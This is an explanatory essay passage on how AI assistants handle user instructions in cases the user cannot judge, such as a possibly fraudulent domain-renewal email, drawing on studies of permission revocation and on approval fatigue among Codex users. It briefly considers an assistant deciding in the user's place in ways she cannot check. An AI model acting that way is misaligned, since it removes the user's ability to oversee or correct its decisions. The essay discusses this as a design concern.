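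All this advice assumes that the user can change her instruction later. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it. Two others turned users' individual decisions into policy and gave them no way to prevent or reverse this. Commercial agents did better, though Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, offered no way to revoke access to a folder within a session. Nobody seems to have tested the 20-case audit as a whole on an AI assistant, and the evidence for its parts comes mostly from simpler systems.

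### Cases she can't judge

The woman gets an email offering to renew her website's address for $19. A friend built the site years ago, and she doesn't know which company manages the address. If she ignores a genuine notice, the site may disappear, but if she pays a scammer, she gives away her card details. Her instruction leaves the message to her, and she can only guess whether it is genuine.

By the earlier calculation, asking her is a waste, because her answer is no more reliable than the instruction. Asking can also do lasting damage, since a person who doesn't understand a question may give an answer that covers many others too, just to stop being asked. OpenAI reports that some Codex users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, through lack of expertise, fatigue or both. Among its own staff's sessions, it found that a sizable minority of users had allowed all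 commands beginning with "python", a program that can run almost any code.

None of the three views helps much here. She has no case judgment for the assistant to respect, and she had no view about website addresses when she wrote her rule. She can't revise one in light of the other until she learns more. If the assistant acts anyway, her instruction no longer summarises what she would decide but authorises the assistant to decide for her.

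Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* compares an AI agent to a legal trustee, who has standing authority, uses discretion and owes loyalty to a beneficiary. The comparison is weakest on accountability. A beneficiary can sue a trustee who carelessly pays a scammer, but the woman can't sue her assistant. A reviewing model might well recognise the scam better than she would, but she couldn't check its decision.

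She will often do better if the assistant turns the question into one she can answer. It could search her email and tell her that she paid a different company $15 for the same address last March, which would give her reason to suspect the new notice even if she knows nothing about websites. She could write, "If I probably can't judge something, tell me what you found, and don't do anything we can't undo." She could also name someone who can judge, such as the friend who built the site.

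Sometimes the search will find nothing, the friend won't reply and the deadline will be that evening. She can't know in advance whether such a notice will be genuine, so when she writes the instruction she has to choose which mistake she would rather risk. "Never pay a company I haven't paid before" would protect her from the scam, but she would lose the website if the notice were genuine and the address had moved to a new company.
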